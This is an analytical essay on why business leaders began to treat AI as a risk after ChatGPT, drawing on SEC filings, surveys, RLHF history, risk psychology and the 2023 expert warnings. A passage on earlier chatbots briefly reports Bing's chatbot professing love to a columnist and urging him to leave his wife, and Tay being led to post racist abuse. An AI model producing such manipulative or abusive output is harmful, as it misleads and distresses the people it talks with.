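# Why company leaders began to worry about AI risk after 2022, and whether the worry will last

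## AI risk in the boardroom before ChatGPT

Artificial intelligence (AI) was an ordinary business tool for years before many business leaders spoke of it as a danger. Companies used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, to catch fraud, rank products and forecast demand. Few warned investors about its risks until after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched the annual filings of more than 7,000 US public companies and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 percent in filings for 2020 to 43 percent in those for 2024.

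Companies were already using machine learning in those years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022), an online survey of 1,492 people in many countries and industries, half the respondents said their organization had adopted AI in at least one function. The share had been 20 percent in 2017, 47 percent in 2018, and 58 percent in 2019. Part of the early rise may come from a change in wording. In 2017 McKinsey asked about AI in a core part of the business or at scale, but in 2018 it counted any single AI capability in a process or product.

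AI use was widespread mainly among very large firms. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 6 percent of 850,000 US firms surveyed in 2018 used any of five AI-related technologies, among them machine learning, machine vision and voice recognition. Weighted by employment, the share was just over 18 percent, and most very large firms reported at least some use. McKinsey's respondents probably lean toward bigger and more digital companies, which would explain much of the gap between the two surveys. Since a typical small firm had no AI to worry about, only the silence of large firms needs explaining.

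### What counts as AI risk, and who counts as an executive

AI risk, in the broad sense, is any harm that people attribute to AI. Surveys and filings often group together three kinds of harm that have little in common. The first is harm to the company itself, through a lawsuit, a security breach, an embarrassing product or a rival that uses AI better. The second is harm to other people, as when a model trained on biased records rejects qualified job applicants, or a fraudster clones a relative's voice. The third is loss of human control, the possibility that very capable AI systems will act against human wishes and nobody will be able to stop or correct them.

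In practice, risks to the public and risks to companies overlap. A biased lending model harms applicants first, and later its owner if they sue. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sorted the statements they read into legal, competitive, reputational and societal risks, and the societal group includes cyberattacks and fraud, which hurt companies as well as the public. Competitive risk differs from the others because a chief executive who fears that rivals will use AI better has a reason to adopt it faster, while one who fears lawsuits has a reason to slow down. Both can truthfully tell a pollster that AI is a risk to the business.

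"Executive" here covers both chief executives and directors, and executive attention means the time, discussion and formal responsibility that they give to a matter. Most chief executives lead firms that use AI, such as banks, retailers and hospital chains, where staff buy or build it for particular jobs. A handful lead firms that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Directors sit on the board and oversee the chief executive on the shareholders' behalf, and mostly do not run anything in the company from day to day. The head of an AI laboratory may worry about losing control of AI while the board of a supermarket chain has never discussed the subject, so we can infer little about one from evidence about the other. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, belong to both groups of firms, because they build advanced AI and also put it into products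 that they sell to everyone else.

### Machine learning as leaders met it

Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2016, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, shows how AI looked to the head of a large company. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, wrote that much of Amazon's machine learning "happens beneath the surface," in demand forecasting, search ranking, product recommendations, merchandising placements, fraud detection and translation. He saw machine learning and AI as an obvious trend that large organizations could find strangely hard to embrace, and he thought the danger was in fighting it. He named no risk from the technology itself. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was just as enthusiastic in the founders' letter in Alphabet's annual report for 2017, where he called the new spring in AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime.

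In McKinsey's 2022 survey, 24 percent of respondents whose organizations had adopted AI reported using it to optimize service operations, the most common use for four years running. Customer segmentation stood at 19 percent, risk modeling at 15, fraud and debt analytics at 11, and sales and demand forecasting at 10. Models for these tasks produce a score, a ranking or a number, which usually goes into another system before anyone outside the technical team sees it. If a forecasting model overestimates demand, the company holds too much stock, and the chief executive would probably hear of it as a stock problem rather than as an AI problem.

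But leaders had talked to machines before ChatGPT, though those machines handled a much narrower range of requests. A third of the adopters in the same survey already used virtual agents or conversational interfaces, which let people converse with software in ordinary language, typed or spoken, in at least one part of the business. Bezos's letter invited shareholders to ask Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for the value of sixty factorial.

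Some people inside these companies did see risks. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021), some respondents said they lacked the leadership backing to put resources into reducing AI risk. A year later McKinsey found no substantial increase since 2019 in the share of organizations mitigating any AI-related risk, and called the lack of change concerning. The exceptions were the companies that earned the most from AI, which more often tested their models and monitored them over time. The respondents came from many functions and levels of seniority, so the surveys record what staff said their companies did and are only indirect evidence of what chief executives thought. But if leaders had taken AI risk seriously, the share of organizations mitigating it would probably have risen noticeably over those three years.

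### Early warnings and how far they reached

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was publicly warning about loss of control over AI well before 2022. His dense book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Bostrom argued that true AI, if achieved, might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Several prominent technology figures took up the theme. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, quotes Bill Gates, who had by then stepped down as Microsoft's chairman, placing himself "in the camp that is concerned about superintelligence," and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, calling it "our greatest existential threat."

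In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a mildly worded open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for research on how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls," and it eventually drew 11,251 signatures. Nearly all the business people among the early signatories built AI for a living. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists all three founders of DeepMind (the London laboratory that Google had bought the year before), several other Google staff, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz, and Musk.

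Musk followed the letter with $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. This was a large sum for the field at the time. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so the donation equaled about five years of their combined spending.

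Sam Altman, now the best-known leader of a frontier laboratory, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. That December he and Musk became co-chairs of the newly founded OpenAI. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a critical essay on the launch, quotes OpenAI's stated aim of advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity. So at least some of the people who would build frontier models were already thinking about loss of control seven years before ChatGPT. An account of what changed after 2022 therefore has to explain mainly why the leaders and boards of ordinary companies began to worry.

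In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go. Anyone could grasp the result without knowing how the software worked, but there is little sign that executives outside the field took it as a warning. Bezos wrote his letter about a year after the match and treated AI as a tailwind. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* mentions the Go result alongside a more practical one, that DeepMind's AI had cut the electricity costs of data centers by managing their cooling. A company that saw AI progress as a way to save on electricity had no particular reason to fear it.

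Managers dealt more directly with disputes over biased or unwelcome uses of AI, because customers, journalists and employees forced companies to respond. Google had blocked searches for apes in its Photos app after the software mislabeled black people as gorillas. In 2018 researchers showed that Microsoft's face-analysis service misread the gender of black women far more often than that of white men, and Microsoft apologized. The same spring thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract that used AI to interpret drone video, and the company later gave up the work. Brin's founders' letter came out during that dispute but did not mention it, as CNBC noted in a story reposted by Public Gaming. Brin did raise safety, in a sentence that ranged from science-fiction fears of sentient machines to the testing of self-driving cars, but the sentence leaves unclear which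 of these worried him.

### The first AI risk factors

The earliest formal warnings from these two companies appear in Form 10-K, the annual report that most US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Item 1A of the report sets out the most significant risks to the company or its securities, according to the SEC's investor guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, and each risk listed there is called a risk factor.

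Microsoft gave AI its own entry among the risk factors in its 10-K for the financial year to June 2018. It warned in the heading that problems with AI in its products may bring "reputational harm or liability," and wrote in the text: "AI algorithms may be flawed. Datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information." Microsoft added that AI products could damage its brand if their effect on human rights, privacy or employment proved controversial. Elsewhere in the risk factors, it noted that new laws on AI might raise its costs. CRN's *Microsoft Warns That Artificial Intelligence, Trade Policies May Present Risks To Business* reported that the company had never before described AI in such detail among its risk factors.

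Alphabet (2018) followed six months later with a single sentence in the annual report it filed in February 2019. The company cautioned that new products, including those built on AI, could create or worsen "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges," which might hurt its brands, demand and revenue. Other large technology companies disclosed less. In its filing that month, Amazon mentioned AI only as one of several areas where it was unclear how existing law applied. In its report for 2017, IBM claimed leadership in AI software but listed no AI risk.

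Both warnings came after the bias disputes and use the same vocabulary. The disputes may have caused them, but neither company explained its timing. Both describe harm to the company as a result of harm to other people, and neither mentions loss of control, although DeepMind's founders, who worked for Alphabet, had signed the 2015 letter.

The form partly explains this. Item 1A, the risk factors section, covers what could make an investment go wrong, so a chief executive who privately feared human extinction would have no obvious place there to say so. The SEC tells investors that in practice the section focuses on the risks themselves rather than on what the company is doing about them.

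The law also sets a threshold for which risks companies must disclose. When Microsoft and Alphabet wrote their first AI warnings, companies had to disclose their "most significant" risks. In 2020 the SEC changed this to "material" risks. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy, hold or sell a security, or how to vote its shares. The Supreme Court set out this standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), where it worried that too low a standard would lead managers to "bury shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information."

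By 2020, the risk-factor sections of companies' annual reports had been growing for years. Anne Beatty and colleagues, whose research the SEC cited, found that these sections grew by more than 50 percent in word count between 2006 and 2014, while the rest of the 10-K grew by about 10 percent. Businesses told the SEC that many companies wrote at length because they believed it limited their legal exposure. This produced a lot of boilerplate, text so general that almost any company could use it. Current rules, as published by FindLaw, discourage companies from listing generic risks and tell them to put any they do list at the end of the section.

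Alphabet's sentence shows that such text can persist for years. Alphabet used a close variant in 2021, moved from the discussion of competition to one about investment in new businesses, and was still using nearly the same words in 2026, after the technology and the public mood had been transformed. Placement is not much of a guide to concern either. The SEC says companies generally list risks in order of importance, yet Alphabet's brief remark was in its first risk factor and Microsoft's much fuller treatment came second to last.

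A new risk factor in a 10-K still has some value as evidence. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the filing, and false or misleading statements in it can lead to enforcement or a lawsuit, so someone senior must have allowed the addition, and a lawyer probably thought it unsafe to leave out. It does not show that the chief executive gave the subject much thought. The absence of a risk factor is harder to interpret, because the company may have judged the risk too small or never considered it. Smaller reporting companies do not have to include risk factors in their 10-Ks.

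The proxy statement is more useful than the 10-K for learning about directors. A company sends it to shareholders before the annual meeting and usually files it a month or two after the 10-K. It typically covers the directors' backgrounds and independence, the board's committees and executive pay. A reader can learn from it whether a company has made a committee responsible for AI or claims that a director knows the field. The minutes of the committee's meetings would show how long it discussed AI and whether any member was worried, but companies do not ordinarily publish them.

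## The view that conversation made the risk visible

One explanation for the change after 2022 is that AI had been capable for some time, and ChatGPT let leaders see this for themselves. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, already existed, but ChatGPT gave anyone a way to try one in ordinary language. According to this explanation, experience changes people's judgments more than reading does, so chief executives and directors who had paid little attention to descriptions of AI changed their minds once they had used it.

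This view fits well with company leaders' earlier silence about AI risk. Forecasting models gave chief executives no visible sign of the risk, and Bostrom and others were warning about machines that nobody could yet try.

### What existed before the launch

The people who built ChatGPT said its underlying technology was much the same as what was already available. OpenAI (2022) released the chatbot free of charge on November 30, 2022, and wrote that its language model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the builders about three months after the launch for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI do what its users want, said the same basic models had been available for almost a year through the company's API (application programming interface), which lets outside developers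 connect their own software to a model. John Schulman, a co-founder, said the models did not differ much in raw ability on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable." Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that the API models and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology," with perhaps a small difference in training.

None of the four expected the chatbot's success. Schulman thought it would gain a following but not mainstream popularity, and Leike said the team did not understand what was driving its popularity. They had a reason to play down its novelty, since they had justified the release partly by saying that similar models were already in use. But their account is probably honest, because the product was a huge success by the time they spoke to Heaven, and a company in that position would more often be tempted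 to claim a breakthrough.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

It also slightly understates the technical changes between GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, and ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text on a web page. Given a question, it might answer or might produce three more questions, since either could plausibly come next on a page. Skilled users got around this by putting worked examples in the prompt, the text they typed in.

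Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the main improvement in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers to a range of requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs from best to worst, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used the reward model's scores to adjust the language model to produce more outputs like those the contractors had ranked highly. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

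The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer was supposed to use only the text supplied, the rate of invented information was 21 percent for InstructGPT, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Most of the contractors had also supplied the preferences used to train the model, but in a preliminary check, contractors who had produced no training data chose InstructGPT about as often.

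People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, but this fell to 71 percent when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples. A tie would be 50 percent, so good prompting closed about two fifths of the gap. An expert could already get from GPT-3 a fair part of what human feedback later gave everyone, which suggests that part of the improvement was in usability rather than ability. Without special precautions, training on human feedback even lowered scores on some public language tests.

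OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation. According to the company, trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and it mixed these with the InstructGPT data, recast as dialogue. It then repeated the ranking and adjusting several times. The launch post illustrates the result with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer treated the visit as real and described how excited he was, while ChatGPT's began with the fact that he had died in 1506.

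The models on the API were changing too. VentureBeat reported on the day of the launch that a new one, davinci-003, used the full RLHF method, while its predecessor, davinci-002, had learned only from human-written demonstrations and highly rated samples. So Leike's remark that the same models had been around for almost a year is true of the underlying GPT-3.5 model, but the finished product was newer. Human feedback falls between a pure interface change, such as the free web page, and a pure model change, such as the GPT-3.5 base, because it added little ability that a benchmark could detect but turned a tool for specialists into one that a company director could use without help.

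### Why talking to a program might change someone's mind

The oldest relevant idea is the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because it converses. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at MIT. It searched each typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the sentence by a fixed rule. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me," a rule could pick out "you" and "me," keep the word between them, and return "What makes you think I hate you." Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask a patient to talk about boats without seeming ignorant of boats. He observed that users credited the program with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability" that it did not have. Some were very hard to convince that they had not been talking to a person.

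*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Joseph Weizenbaum wanted ELIZA to be a platform for studying conversation between people and machines. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *ELIZA* page, he meant to show how superficial such conversation was and was dismayed when users took it seriously.

The effect is still strong. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cite a survey of 300 US residents in which 67 percent attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. Frequent users did so more, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), though the correlation doesn't show whether using ChatGPT creates this impression or results from it. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's self-reflection and displays of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than how much it appeared to know.

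That partly supports the interface view. The ELIZA effect can explain why a chatbot holds a leader's attention, but not why the leader would worry. People who sense a mind in a program may well like or trust it. Weizenbaum's users talked to ELIZA about their troubles, and many people now confide in ChatGPT. A board can also fear a lawsuit over a chatbot's mistakes without any member thinking the chatbot has a mind.

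The availability heuristic is a simpler source of worry about mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one study, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words like "ask," and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. People also use the heuristic for one-off events, for example when they judge a politician's chance of losing an election by thinking of ways it could happen.

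In 2021 a director asked about AI risk might have struggled to think of a single example. Two years later the same director could remember a chatbot inventing a court case, and from that could easily imagine an employee sending a similar fabrication to a client. Availability explains why vivid cases like this matter, but it gives no special role to using the system oneself, because an example from a newspaper comes to mind as readily as one from the director's own screen. Schulman recalled his Twitter feed filling up with ChatGPT screenshots in the days after the launch, so many people must have first seen the chatbot in somebody else's conversation.

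### Experience does not always make people more careful

The third step assumes that direct experience affects people more than description does, and there is good evidence that it often does. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) tried to explain why global warming alarmed so few people. She found that worry is what drives people to take precautions, and that recent personal experience strongly affects how they judge a risk. AI before ChatGPT is a close parallel, since most leaders learned of both dangers through expert forecasts.

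But one result from the research on experience fits poorly with the interface view. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds, and the other half learned what each option paid by pressing two unlabeled buttons as often as they liked before choosing. One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

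Experience made the students more willing to risk a rare loss, largely because their samples were small. The typical student pressed the buttons only about 15 times per problem, and in so few trials a rare event usually turns up less often than its true odds suggest, or not at all. Across the six problems, 78 percent of the students in the experience group saw the rare outcome less often than expected. Later work found the same pattern but a smaller effect. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average gap of about 19 percentage points for choices between a safe and a risky option, compared with 36 points across the original problems.

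If executives learn as these students did, a few weeks with ChatGPT should have made them less worried about catastrophes. They would have asked for a speech or a summary, got one, and seen nothing terrible happen. People can become more cautious when the rare event does happen. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers who braked and turned more gently for at least two months after a severe collision, before their riskier habits partly returned. Hardly any executive had a comparable experience with ChatGPT.

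A defender of the interface view can reply that ChatGPT's faults were common. A user who asked it about a familiar subject would soon catch an invented fact, and people learn quite well from experience about frequent events. This reply works for errors and embarrassing output, which users can see, but much less well for loss of control, which nobody experienced by using a chatbot in 2022. Someone who watched ChatGPT draft a passable contract learned something about what AI could do, but still had to work out from that what might go wrong.

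### The case for gradual release

OpenAI, for its part, saw early public release as a way to learn about AI's safety problems. The launch post described ChatGPT as a step in "iterative deployment" and said that lessons from releasing GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex had shaped its safeguards. Leike told Heaven that it is very hard to foresee a system's real safety problems before people use it. Liam Fedus, who also helped build ChatGPT, described a cycle of deploying, getting feedback and refining.

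A broader version of the argument says that the rest of society learns from early releases too, not only the developer. If AI reaches the public in modest steps, lawmakers, companies and ordinary users can adjust to each system before a stronger one arrives. They would have no time to adjust if a laboratory worked in secret until it had something very powerful. This version depends on the interface view, because releasing systems early helps society to react only if people learn from encountering them.

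Something like this happened at OpenAI. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that ChatGPT's popularity made problems the company already knew about "bubble up and become critical." The faults became much more pressing even though the staff had learned little new about them. This is a small example from a frontier laboratory, and it concerns bias and misuse, but it is the clearest case on record of the mechanism the interface view proposes.

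Gradual release can also make people complacent. Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most exposed to Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that residents ignore volcanologists' warnings and offers of money to move partly because they have gone so long without an eruption. A series of AI releases without a disaster could have the same effect on a board, even if each system is more dangerous than the last. OpenAI also deserves little credit for foresight, since the public reaction to ChatGPT surprised its own staff.

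### Talking machines that caused less alarm

If conversation alone made AI seem risky, earlier conversational systems should have had some of the same effect. The table lists the main ones.

| System | Who could talk to it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Siri (2011) and Alexa (2014) | Anyone with the device | A limited set of spoken requests |
| Tay (2016) | Anyone on Twitter | Short, loose chat |
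| GPT-3 (2020) | Developers, at first from a waiting list | A wide range of writing tasks, with careful prompting |
| LaMDA (2022) | Mainly Google staff | Fluent conversation on almost any subject |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Anyone with a free account | A wide range of tasks, from plain requests |
| Bing's chatbot (2023) | People from a waiting list | Similar tasks, with a newer model and web search |

Siri and Alexa are the hardest cases for the simple version of this view. Hundreds of millions of people, surely including executives, spoke to them in ordinary language for years. The assistants set timers and answered simple questions, and when they couldn't handle a request, they apologized or searched the web. Using them taught people that talking machines were limited. This may even have delayed concern, since leaders who had used Alexa had some reason to think they knew what conversational AI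 was like.

An embarrassing, widely reported chatbot failure did not quickly lead companies to list AI as a risk. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, users quickly got it to post racist abuse, and the company took it down within a day. Microsoft did not give AI its own risk factor until 2018, and most other companies waited much longer. Tay looked like one company's bad product, and few executives elsewhere planned to use anything similar, so they had little reason to see its failure as a warning about their own business.

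GPT-3 was the opposite case, a capable model that few people outside the field had tried. It is the view's best evidence, but OpenAI's customers could already type to GPT-3 in plain language on a web page called the Playground, and Ouyang and colleagues classed about 8 percent of the requests they collected from users as chat. They also had to ask contractors to write the first plain instructions for training, because people seldom sent such requests to the ordinary GPT-3. The public lacked free access and a model that responded well to someone with no practice. A chat window attached to the 2020 model would have supplied only the access, and many visitors would probably have found the model erratic and left.

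The case of Google's LaMDA allows a comparison between someone who talked with a system and people who only read about it. In 2022 a Google engineer said that LaMDA, an internal conversational system, was sentient, because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and its own awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, as *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* recounts. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* treats the affair as part of a wider habit, among scholars as well as journalists, of describing language models in human terms. The story was in the news for a few weeks and had little effect in boardrooms. The engineer, who knew how such systems worked, found his own conversations persuasive, while readers, who had only his description and some transcripts, mostly did not, as the interface view predicts. But readers in 2022 also had good reason to doubt the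 claim, since it was about sentience and the experts thought it false.

Bing's chatbot is evidence against this view. By the time it came out in February 2023, tens of millions of people had used ChatGPT, and a chat window was no longer a novelty. Within days reporters were publishing conversations that had unsettled them, including one in which the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The format was much like ChatGPT's, but the model was newer, an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had adapted for search, and it behaved differently. So the new alarm must have come mostly from the model's behavior. But the reporters still needed a long conversation to bring that behavior out, and talk of love is the kind of emotional display that makes people sense a mind.

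Together, the cases suggest that general alarm required both a capable model and a way for ordinary people to use it. But the pattern comes from half a dozen examples, chosen because they are famous, and other explanations would fit them too. For instance, investors and journalists were paying more attention to AI in 2022 than in 2016.

### How much the interface can explain

The chat interface most convincingly explains when the reaction began. GPT-3.5 had finished training early in 2022 and InstructGPT had been available since January of that year, so model capabilities alone do not easily explain why the public reacted only in the last days of November. The interface also explains why the reaction spread so far beyond specialists, but it explains less about what company leaders feared. Users encounter invented facts and offensive replies in conversation. The fears that a rival will automate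 its work faster, or that criminals will use AI to write malicious code, depend on the model being good at those tasks, so a simple chatbot such as ELIZA would not have raised them even on the same free web page.

The fourth step, from using ChatGPT to taking AI risk seriously, has the least direct support. Companies' first announced reactions were mostly enthusiastic. Heaven noted that within about three months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI, and the consulting firm Bain was planning to use OpenAI's models in marketing for clients including Coca-Cola. Leaders may want to buy a powerful tool before they think about its dangers, and some of the risk they later reported may have been the risk of buying too slowly.

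A proper test of whether talking to ChatGPT made leaders worry would compare leaders who used it early with similar leaders who did not, ideally before the expert warnings of spring 2023 reached both groups. Surveys that asked the same question before and after the launch, such as the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, are weaker evidence because the launch, the news coverage and the warnings came within a few months of one another, which makes their effects hard to separate.

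## The view that capability, expert warnings and competition did it

Other explanations give the chat window a much smaller role. Some people credit the models' abilities, because by March 2023 they did well enough on professional tests that managers had to take notice. Others credit the scientists and laboratory heads who warned that spring that AI might cause a catastrophe. A third explanation is competition. Rivals were spending money on AI and customers were leaving for it, so chief executives had to respond whether or not they feared the technology.

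### A model that could pass the exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. On the capability view, this release mattered more than the launch of ChatGPT, whose first model wrote fluently but failed at much professional work.

The bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass, became the standard illustration of the models' progress. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), published the month after ChatGPT's launch, found that GPT-3.5 scored about 17 percent behind human test-takers on the multiple-choice part. Three months later, OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam. Paying subscribers used GPT-4 through nearly the same ChatGPT interface as the older model.

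That figure was too generous. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes a reanalysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups. He placed it at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys, but only the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys on the written parts. Even so, a model that scored near the middle of qualified attorneys overall was a large advance on one that could not pass the multiple-choice section. But executives in the spring of 2023 had heard "top 10 percent," so some of the effect that this view attributes to the model came from the announcement.

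Bill Gates is the best single case for the capability view, because he changed his mind before ChatGPT came out. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, he describes challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for high school students. He expected the work to take two or three years. That September he watched OpenAI's staff give the model 60 multiple-choice questions. It got 59 right, and an outside expert gave its exam the top mark. His case fits the capability view better than the interface view, although a defender of the interface view could also claim it, since Gates saw the model at work. He had been meeting the team since 2016, and it was the model's performance that astonished him in September.

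Gates was more excited than afraid after the demonstration. He wrote in March 2023 that the possibility of AI running out of control was "no more urgent today" than before the recent advances, and that none of them had brought machines substantially closer to setting their own goals. He had said years earlier that superintelligence concerned him, so the demonstration seems to have changed his view of AI's importance but hardly changed his view of its dangers.

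When a model improves, managers notice that it can do a task they pay people for, someone proposes using it, and the board then has to ask what happens if it makes a mistake or a competitor adopts it first. If this is right, concern should have risen more after GPT-4 than in December 2022, and it should rise again with each much better model even if the interface stays the same. Law, software, publishing and education should have reacted before mining or construction, because language models could do more of their work. Leaders should also name risks that come from a model's competence, such as lost jobs or skilled fraud, whereas the interface view predicts that they will name faults users see for themselves, such as invented facts.

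### The warnings of spring 2023

On this view, leaders became worried because the experts they would normally trust told them to worry. Most directors cannot judge a language model themselves, so they rely on people who can. A busy chief executive could ignore Bostrom, a philosopher writing about machines that did not exist, more easily than the people who had built the technology.

The first big warning came eight days after GPT-4's release. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and the letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

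Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on May 1. Hinton had done much of the early research behind neural networks, the kind of software that language models run on. He had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). His reasons were that GPT-4 already knew far more than any one person, and that digital systems can run as many identical copies, which can all immediately have whatever one copy learns. He wanted to discuss safety without considering Google's business, and said, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

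On May 30, a one-sentence statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among its signatories Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) notes that no executives from the major laboratories had signed the pause letter. However, that letter had also called for much more.

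Argument can change minds without a new product. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard, where 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20 percent lowered them. Most executives in 2023 were also new to the subject, but they had not chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and a survey taken just after an event doesn't show how long the change lasted.

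The effect of a warning also depends on when people hear it. The 2015 open letter had changed little in boardrooms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares two resignations. Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and a nearly identical one by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September 2026 drew more than 100 million. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed, partly because most Americans had by then turned against data centers. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, which can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and they hear it more often because it seems plausible.

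If warnings were the main cause, concern should have jumped in late March and again in May 2023. It should have reached all industries at about the same time, since mining and software executives read the same newspapers, and leaders should have named the risks in the warnings, above all loss of control. The evidence fits the last prediction poorly. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish press articles, found that after ChatGPT's release articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks rose only modestly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies mention legal and competitive risks most often in US annual reports, although securities filings are a poor source of evidence about fears of extinction.

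A weaker version of the view is still plausible. The warnings may have let directors raise AI risk without looking foolish, and boards may then have discussed lawsuits and data leaks because those were the risks they knew how to manage. This version is hard to test because it fits almost any list of risks a company might produce.

### Rivals, customers and the share price

On May 1, 2023, the day Hinton's departure became news, Chegg, an online company that sold study help to students, reported its quarterly earnings. Its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT had not noticeably affected new accounts early in the year, but that student interest in it had spiked since March and was now hurting growth. The shares fell by more than 49 percent the next day, Fortune (2023) reported. Rosensweig soon described himself as a "poster child" for disruption by AI. By October 2025,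 according to Fortune (2025), Chegg was restructuring under pressure from AI competitors and had reinstated Rosensweig as chief executive after a period as executive chairman.

Rosensweig would have had to spend a great deal of time on AI that spring even if he had never feared it or tried it, because students left, revenue suffered, and shareholders reacted within a day. Any chief executive whose company sold something that a chatbot might supply for free could then expect the same question from analysts. Corporate customers can also make executives address AI by asking how their companies use it and what happens to customers' data.

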